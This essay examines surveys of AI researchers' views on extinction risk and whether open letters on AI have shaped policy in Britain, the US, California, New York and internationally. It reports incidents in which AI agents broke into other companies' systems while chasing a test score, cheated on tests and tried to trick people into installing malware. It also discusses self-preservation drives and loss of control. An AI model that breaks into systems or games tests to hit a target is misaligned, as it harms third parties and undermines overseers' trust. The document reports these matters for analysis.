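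AI researchers who warn of human extinction have no comparable record. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low, but he also puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. The second estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so it is consistent with the first, but outsiders can't check it.

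Researchers can now point to both incidents and test results. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Agents run by Anthropic and Meta have also intruded on other organisations' systems, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. The computer scientist Dawn Song signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software.

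This is good evidence that a capable system will sometimes break rules to reach a target, and that it has the skill to do damage. Extinction would require much more capable systems that people cannot stop and that keep breaking rules after developers have tried to train them not to. Results from current models are evidence about whether that training works, but much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a system more capable than themselves. Physicists could calculate how a larger bomb would behave, but nobody knows how to predict from a break-in what a more capable system could do.

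The mechanism many researchers fear most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this idea was abstract until recently, and that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about where it would lead.

AI researchers have one advantage over the physicians, who had no special insight into whether a nuclear war would happen. Researchers know how AI systems work and fail, so the likelihood of a disaster is closer to their expertise. People dispute that likelihood, while nobody needs an expert to explain that extinction would be bad. But because the researchers' warning is about how likely a disaster is, it is a forecast.

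### Nuclear war or nuclear winter?

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack (2024) objected in *Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay, that comparing AI to the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They prefer a comparison with nuclear winter, where damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Their examples of AI's effects are disinformation, polarising social media algorithms and synthetic media that wear down trust.

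This comparison describes the evidence well. The case for nuclear winter came from models, and climate scientists revised the first estimates within three years. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) was still asking specialists what they knew, and whether any nuclear war could be small enough to stay safely below the threshold. A profession with evidence this uncertain should give ranges and expect to revise them.

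The comparison with nuclear winter fits the danger itself less well. Nuclear winter has a known trigger and mechanism, and scientists could check part of the theory when Kuwait's oil wells burned. The social harms in the essay are already happening, and it is hard to see how they would lead to extinction. Researchers who fear losing control of AI often expect something faster. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted by Axios, compares the coming "intelligence explosion", a rapid succession of AI systems each building a better one, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. That comparison is also imperfect, because nobody can calculate what AI research would need to sustain such an explosion the way physicists can calculate how much uranium sustains a chain reaction.

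### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Two large surveys bear on how widely the rest of the field shares the signatories' fears, and at first sight they contradict each other.

In the first survey, conducted in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability given to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. About 38 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more.

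Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction itself, with median answers of 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. The broadest version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A narrower one counted only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, yet 51 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent for the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so a gap that small could be chance, but readers still shouldn't treat these estimates as precise.

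Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when they asked about every occupation, the date for the same odds was 2116. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. Conitzer, however, now lists mathematics among the abilities that make recursive self-improvement plausible. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting.

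Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. That is a reason to examine the survey's questions closely, but the researchers who ran it also published the optimistic findings, including that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

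Researchers at University College London (UCL) ran the second survey in June and July 2024, a few months before AI companies began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. The team deliberately avoided asking for predictions, explaining in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it valued researchers' views for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power.

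O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team classed only 3.4 percent of the answers, about 126, as existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). The team presents the result as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks.

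The 3.4 percent depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0 percent of answers were about alignment and control, and 1.0 percent were about humans losing power to AI. The three add up to 8.4 percent, nearly as much as misinformation, though the true share may be lower because the team could assign one answer to several categories. Loss of control would still not come first on any fair grouping, because merging malicious use with misuse would make that category larger too. But readers who see only "3 percent" will probably underestimate how many researchers had a related concern.

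### How both results can be true

In the 2023 results, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was about 5 percent. Out of every 100 researchers, 42 put the chance below 5 percent, 20 put it at 5 percent or somewhat more, and 38 put it at 10 percent or more.

Suppose a second survey asks the same 100 researchers what worries them most. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may answer "misinformation", because she has seen some and is certain that AI spreads it. A colleague who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may answer "jobs", because a friend has just lost one. If 97 researchers name concerns like these and three name extinction, the second survey's figure for extinction will be 3 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly.

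The 3 percent is the share of people who named extinction, while the 5 percent is the median probability assigned to it. Either can change without the other. If all 100 people gave extinction a 5 percent chance but worried more about fraud, the median would be 5 percent and nobody would name extinction. If three people were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, the median would be zero and 3 percent would name it.

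Doctors would probably have given a similar pair of answers. If a pollster in 1981 had asked American physicians what most worried them about their patients' health, most would presumably have said smoking or heart disease, and their answers would not have shown how likely they thought a nuclear war was.

The UCL result therefore doesn't prove that researchers dismiss the risk of extinction, and the 2023 result doesn't prove that they are preoccupied with it. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs the probability, even though it is unreliable. The ranking is more useful for learning which problems researchers want the government to tackle first.

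Answers change with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that asked computational linguists whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, about 5 percent of the target population, 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 percent could reasonably have given either answer, depending on how they understood "plausible."

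Experts' estimates also depend on the conditions a question sets. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. Two researchers who agree on the risk at each speed could therefore give very different overall estimates because they expect different speeds.

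### Causes and remedies

Haas expected the members of an epistemic community to share causal beliefs and a policy aim. AI researchers disagree more about these than about whether a risk exists.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements. This is a reasonable position, because a risk can deserve researchers' concern even if people generally overstate it.

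Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to cluster around two views of AI. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Which view a person holds largely determines how they explain an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who sees AI as a tool will look for a badly designed test, while someone who sees it as an agent will treat the incident as an early sign of AI pursuing its own goals.

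Many respondents did not know the arguments behind the warnings. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Thirty-three percent said the same of the alignment problem, a much more basic idea. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concluded that advocates should start by teaching the concepts.

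That may be right, but the correlation has other explanations. People who are already worried read more about the danger. About 9 percent of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and including them would by itself produce some of the correlation. Knowing the vocabulary of one school of thought is also a poor test of whether someone understands the danger. The safety researchers knew less about some standard machine learning methods than the rest of the sample did.

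Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers say this is not an estimate for the field. They sought out people who had published on the subject or attended workshops about it, and found others through personal recommendations.

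The interviews are more useful for showing why researchers disagree. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research, which they expected AI to do fairly soon, and having good ideas for research. A PhD student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise rare valuable ideas, and that a model trained on existing work will tend to produce ordinary ones. If so, automated research would speed up until it ran out of good ideas to test. Eleven participants discussed computing power as a limit, although some thought engineers would overcome it.

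Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each group could explain why the other was wrong. An academic said that scepticism is part of university culture, and another participant said that anyone at a university who brought up an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. A company researcher said that his colleagues had repeatedly seen confident objections fail. But companies also attract believers, and sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. An official would therefore hear different forecasts depending on whom she invited, and these explanations don't settle which group is right.

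The participants were split on red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. But almost all favoured transparency measures, such as making companies report how far they have automated their own research.

Respondents to the larger survey also broadly agreed on mild measures but were divided on strong ones. In 2023, 70 percent of those who answered told Grace and colleagues that society should give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49 percent in 2016. But when asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Most also attributed people's concerns about future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

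On these figures, a group could fairly claim in 2023 that most of the field wanted more work on safety, but not that most wanted to slow down.

### Do low response rates bias the results?

Most people who received these invitations ignored them.

| Study | Date | Sample | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading venues | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 7.6% |
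| Field | Published 2025 | 111 researchers and engineers | 10% |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 interviews | 14% |

The UCL survey's 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3 percent of those invited finished it. The team sent 99,516 invitations and analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the invitations.

A low response rate does no harm if people ignore a survey for reasons unrelated to their opinions. It biases the result if, say, worried people are more likely to answer. In 2023, 15 percent of those invited took part, and 38 percent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Worried respondents therefore made up

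0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 6 percent

of everyone invited. If none of the people who stayed silent agreed with them, the true figure for the whole group would be 6 percent. If all of them did, it would be 91 percent. Arithmetic alone can't narrow that range, so the result depends on what one assumes about the silent majority.

Extreme assumptions are not plausible, though. Suppose that people who ignored the invitation were only half as likely to be worried, so that 19 percent of them gave such an estimate. The figure for the whole group would be

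0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 19 ≈ 22 percent.

That is still more than a fifth of the researchers at the field's main venues. By the same test, if nonrespondents to the UCL survey were three times as likely as respondents to name existential risk, the overall share would rise only to about 10 percent. So even a fairly strong bias would leave a substantial minority who take extinction seriously and a small minority who name it first.

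Grace and colleagues also did more than O'Donovan and colleagues to prevent self-selection. They paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10 percent of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so the survey had not attracted only enthusiasts. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants and assume some self-selection. Their questions about risk and responsibility may have attracted researchers who think about society more than most of their colleagues do.

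Field's survey is also small. With 111 respondents, chance alone could move a figure such as 77 percent by about eight points either way, and his results for safety researchers come from about ten people.

### Has opinion shifted in 2026?

All four studies finished before the break-ins of 2026. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general models. This looks like a large change from 2023, when 35 percent preferred slower progress.

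That comparison is not reliable without knowing whom the new survey reached, how many of them answered and what choices it offered. Respondents to the 2023 question were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, and stopping was not among the options.

Who is surveyed can affect the results as much as a change of opinion. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. That was about twice the share among the conference authors surveyed in 2023. Specialists in AI risk are another unusual group. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study of 272 of them in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five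 years if nobody did more to prevent it. But the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction.

Dramatic news may not raise researchers' estimates of risk. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues. The forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer, but the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, where it had been since 2016, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. The break-ins might have a different effect because they show AI systems misbehaving, while ChatGPT mainly showed that such systems were capable.

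There are some signs of change. In July, 1,171 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Field and colleagues note that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, scheduled a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, so the subject has become more respectable among academics. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* credited incidents and researchers' warnings with moving the subject to the centre of public debate.

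These are signs that more researchers are speaking about the danger, which is easier when colleagues already do. Their opinions have probably become more cautious too, but nobody can say by how much without asking a comparable sample the 2023 questions again.

### A field without a register

The public can tell who is a doctor because doctors need a licence, which a medical board can take away. An association such as the American Medical Association can also adopt a position through its delegates. AI researchers don't need a licence and have no single professional body. Nobody has to join the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to do research or lead a laboratory.

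Survey researchers therefore have to decide who counts as an AI researcher. O'Donovan and colleagues found "no readily available list" of AI researchers, so they collected papers posted to a preprint site in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, including engineers who applied AI in other sciences and social scientists who studied its use. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, but 32 said it did not involve AI at all. Field accepted anyone with one peer-reviewed paper or a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning. Grace and colleagues required a recent publication at a leading venue, which is stricter but leaves out company researchers whose employers no longer let them publish.

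That omission matters because much of the most advanced work now takes place inside companies. In the UCL sample, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, and that distance from it makes people more confident. Yet Field and colleagues found that, among their interviewees, those at the leading companies were the most certain that AI would automate AI research.

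The two teams probably mean different things by closeness. A professor may understand the mathematics of learning better than most company engineers, while the engineers have used models that the professor has never seen. Experience with unreleased models seems more relevant to a warning about future systems, but the people who have it are paid by the companies concerned and own shares in them.

The surveys also underrepresent China. Only 8 percent of the UCL respondents who named a country worked there, far below China's share of global AI research, and the survey was available only in English. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there who discuss an intelligence explosion online think it is impossible or years away. One professor's impression is weak evidence, but a warning that seems to come mainly from Americans and Europeans will have the problem Lown tried to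 avoid by recruiting Soviet doctors.

AI researchers have no professional register, so nobody can say what fraction of them has signed a statement. Estimates of the field's size in the 2010s already differed by a factor of more than ten. Critics can therefore dismiss signatories as outsiders, and organisers can count almost anyone as an expert. A group that wants to speak for the field could first define it, for example as everyone who published at certain conferences in the past two years. It could then ask a random sample of those people whether they agree with the exact wording of its statement, and publish how many agreed, disagreed or did not reply.

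## Have scientists' open letters on AI moved governments?

Ministers have quoted scientists' open letters on AI, even though it is unclear whom the signatories represent. Some governments have since done things the signatories wanted, but it is harder to tell whether they did so because of the letters.

A warning can affect policy at three levels. The easiest to reach is the agenda, where officials set aside time to discuss a danger. The next is a text, such as a law, an executive order or an international declaration. The hardest is conduct, where a company or government agency does something it would not otherwise have done. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, Reagan told anti-nuclear protesters in 1982 that he was with them, but the United States kept testing nuclear weapons for another ten years.

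Academics and campaign groups outside the AI companies organised these six statements, among many others.

| Date | Organiser | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 50,000 within two months |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and executives |
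| September 2025 | A coalition of research and policy groups | Agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 | More than 200 prominent people |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | About 50,000 at first |
| September 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum | Put independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company | More than 100 experts |
| October 2026 | AI and security researchers | Create an international body for containment standards and incident reports | About 400 scientists |

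### The pause letter

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training a successor, so he thought the demand was rather silly. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had incorporated his own AI company two weeks before the letter appeared.

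Lawmakers did take up the letter. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They thought parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its main message. They promised to write rules for general-purpose models into the Act and asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission to call a summit. This is better evidence than most, because officials rarely name a letter and say what they will do about it. But the EU's member states had already put general-purpose AI into their own draft of the Act in December 2022, and ChatGPT's success would probably have made the Parliament address the subject anyway. The letter may have hurried the negotiators a little.

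For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, most of them early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

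The signatories interviewed had signed mainly to draw attention to their concerns. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed to alert regulators, who he expected would make a difference where a thousand signatures would not. Most of the interviewees worried about misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. The University College London survey found much the same concerns a year later.

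Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted took part, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Still, a signature is clearly weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. An official who read the letter as mass support for a pause would have misunderstood many of the people in this sample. All of them agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none thought the free market could handle it alone. A letter limited to those two points would have represented them better, though it would have been less newsworthy.

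### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, avoided this problem by limiting its statement on extinction to 22 words, which call only for reducing the risk to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, also signed. The Decoder noted that LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Meta, had not, and Meta was also missing from the list.

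Some signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement came from outside AI. The center names Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Both could speak with authority about nuclear war, which the statement lists alongside AI as a risk, but not about AI itself.

Someone could sign this sentence while opposing every proposed AI regulation, which made it easy to sign and just as easy for politicians to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September 2023, and the British prime minister quoted it six weeks later.

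### The Bletchley summit and Britain's institute

Britain offers the strongest case that any of the letters influenced a government. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October 2023, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The following week he hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The quotation and the timing are consistent with influence, but whether the statement changed policy also depends on what the government was already doing before it was published.

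- 13 March 2023: the government promises a taskforce on foundation models, meaning large general-purpose AI models.
- 22 March: the pause letter appears.
- 29 March: in a policy paper on regulating AI, the government mentions existential risk only in passing.
- 24 April: the taskforce gets £100 million.
- 24 May: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement refers to "existential threats".
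- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement. Sunak responds that the government is looking at it very carefully.
- 7 June: the government announces the summit.

The government had promised the taskforce before either letter appeared, so the letters can't have created it. But the taskforce's first purpose was largely to help Britain build and adopt AI, and over the summer it became a body for testing dangerous capabilities. The letters could have contributed to that change and to the choice of safety as the summit's subject. The prime minister quoted a warning of extinction only seven months after a policy paper that barely mentioned existential risk.

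However, the company heads had a chance to persuade Sunak first. His office was already writing about existential threats six days before the statement, after a meeting with three of the men who signed it. In the speech, he said he was acting because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". He also said that some experts thought loss of control would never happen. By his own account, he gave more weight to the companies' warnings than to any agreement among scientists, and the two cannot be separated in a statement that both groups signed.

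Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. The statement contained no policy, so he could cite it in support of the policy he preferred. This fits Haas's account of leaders who use experts partly to support a course they already like. Sunak's argument that companies should not mark their own homework was still a good reason to build a testing institute, with or without the statement.

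At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did not mention extinction. The open letters affected what governments wrote, but the effect was weak because the declaration bound nobody.

The institute did change practice. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which no government could have done two years earlier. The institute has also lasted. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving the institute early access to their models. The block suggests that this access was valuable.

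Political interest in AI safety faded much faster. In May 2024, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reported leading researchers' complaints that governments had not done enough. One pointed out that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration, and within days Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. This fits Haas's point about institutions, since the staff and the testing agreements remained after politicians lost interest.

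### Biden's executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its strongest provision required developers to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of safety tests. That threshold was higher than the estimated computation used to train any model then on the market, so it applied to the next generation of models. Officials enforced the provision through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from industry.

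The order cites none of the letters, but parts of it resemble a little-noticed section of the pause letter. Besides the pause, the signatories had asked governments to track powerful AI systems and large stores of computing power, and had asked for watermarking to help people recognise AI-generated content. The order contained reporting rules for large models and large computing clusters, and it required the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on watermarking.

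That is a closer match than anything in Britain, but it is not good evidence of influence, because others had already proposed the same things. Researchers had been writing about regulating computing power for years, Altman had proposed licences for powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, and seven companies had promised the White House in July to develop watermarks. The government's standards agency had also published a framework for managing AI risks two months before the pause letter. The signatories probably helped make these existing ideas look urgent.

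Officials can also pick up ideas in ways that no document will show. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain that year, and that it gave him more to worry about. The film may have added as much to Biden's general alarm about AI as a letter signed by professors, though it wouldn't explain the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

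By January 2024, the Commerce Department was using the executive order to require the leading developers to report their safety tests. But a president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Whatever the letters contributed to the order therefore lasted about fifteen months.

### California and New York

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is more directly linked to a campaign group than any national policy is. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its official sponsors, which are outside groups that promote a bill and often help write it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state could have sued developers if they neglected these duties and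 a catastrophe followed.

Experts then disagreed publicly about the bill. Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the state's leaders in support. LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image database had helped start the boom in machine learning. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, cited Li when she opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a risky setting might be just as dangerous.

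Haas's theory predicts roughly this result when experts disagree in public, and many of California's technology companies also asked Newsom to veto the bill.

The aftermath of the veto was more encouraging for experts. Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI. Its June 2025 report recommended that companies publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored the vetoed bill, amended his new bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The legislature named the working group in the opening section of the law.

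An observer can trace the report's advice into a bill, SB 53, and then into law, which is not possible for any of the open letters. But the governor commissioned the report, and one of its leaders had opposed SB 1047, the bill that Hinton and Bengio wanted. The letters and their organisers still played a part, because without SB 1047 there would have been no veto and probably no working group. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, with no shutdown requirement and no special liability for catastrophes. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mainly made an existing practice mandatory and added fines.

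New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating a weaker version close to California's law. The maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million.

In September 2026, some of the legislators behind these laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). As evidence of the danger, they cited reports of AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They did not mention any scientists' letter, though they may have absorbed the scientists' argument years earlier. They asked AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. This is close to what the pause letter asked for in 2023, but the wording echoes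 *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by company employees.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

The organisers of the 2025 statements asked for more than earlier organisers had, and got less. On 22 September Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the call for red lines in a speech at the United Nations, CoinGeek reported. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never do with them. One suggestion was a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Two days after the speech, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

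This was a good request because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether governments meet it. They will almost certainly miss it. Six weeks before the end of 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was still warning about the lack of global governance of AI, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

The October 2025 statement called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Governments would lift the ban only once there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and strong public support for it. The consensus condition would be hard to apply because the field has no register of its members.

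CyberScoop lists signatories as different as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, as well as Hinton, Bengio and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* counted 50,000 names early on. Such a varied list makes the cause harder to dismiss as partisan, and the experiments on trust suggest that this matters a good deal. But Bannon and Rice know no more about superintelligence than other well-informed people, so each name of this kind makes the statement less like a profession's warning and more like a petition. The campaign has continued in that direction with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The organisations behind it include a teachers' union, an actors' union, a congress of Christian leaders and a conservative family institute.

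Neither the United States nor China has adopted anything like the prohibition. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that Trump and the Chinese authorities were both dismissing AI executives' safety warnings as fearmongering.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 more than 100 experts, including Hinton, signed a letter asking that every frontier AI company admit independent evaluators. The evaluators would review the models, any real-world harm, and how the companies train and oversee their systems (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who used to lead an evaluation team at Anthropic, said companies should not be "grading their own homework". Sunak had used nearly the same phrase three years earlier. Britain had since built its institute, but companies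 still decided how much outsiders could see.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do what this letter asks, but the letter can't be credited with those promises. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported both on 16 September, two days before the news coverage of the letter. The proposal to give evaluators offices, badges and company laptops came from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Congress also had a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, under which outside experts would judge whether companies' safety plans were adequate. Fortune (2026) published an argument for it in August.

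The letter could still put pressure on companies that had promised nothing, and make it more embarrassing for Anthropic and OpenAI to back out. One reason for caution is that the organiser, the AI Evaluator Forum, is a coalition of groups that test AI systems for safety, and its members stand to get much of the work if companies and governments agree to the request. Matias admitted to the same kind of stake. Nobody else is as well qualified to do the testing, but officials should know about the testers' stake.

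### The October 2026 letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries responded to the summer's break-ins by asking organisations that build or test AI with hacking abilities to adopt strict containment at once, including complete isolation from outside networks. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of failures that would eventually become public. EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) reports that they described the failures to date as irresponsible lapses in ordinary cybersecurity.

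Of the six statements, this one probably best matches its request to its signatories' expertise. Computer security researchers know how to isolate a dangerous program, and David Lie of the University of Toronto told Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that people from both the AI and security communities had shaped the letter. No signatory had to accept a forecast about extinction. LeCun did not sign. According to Reuters' summary of his view, the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, and the signatories seem to agree with him on that point.

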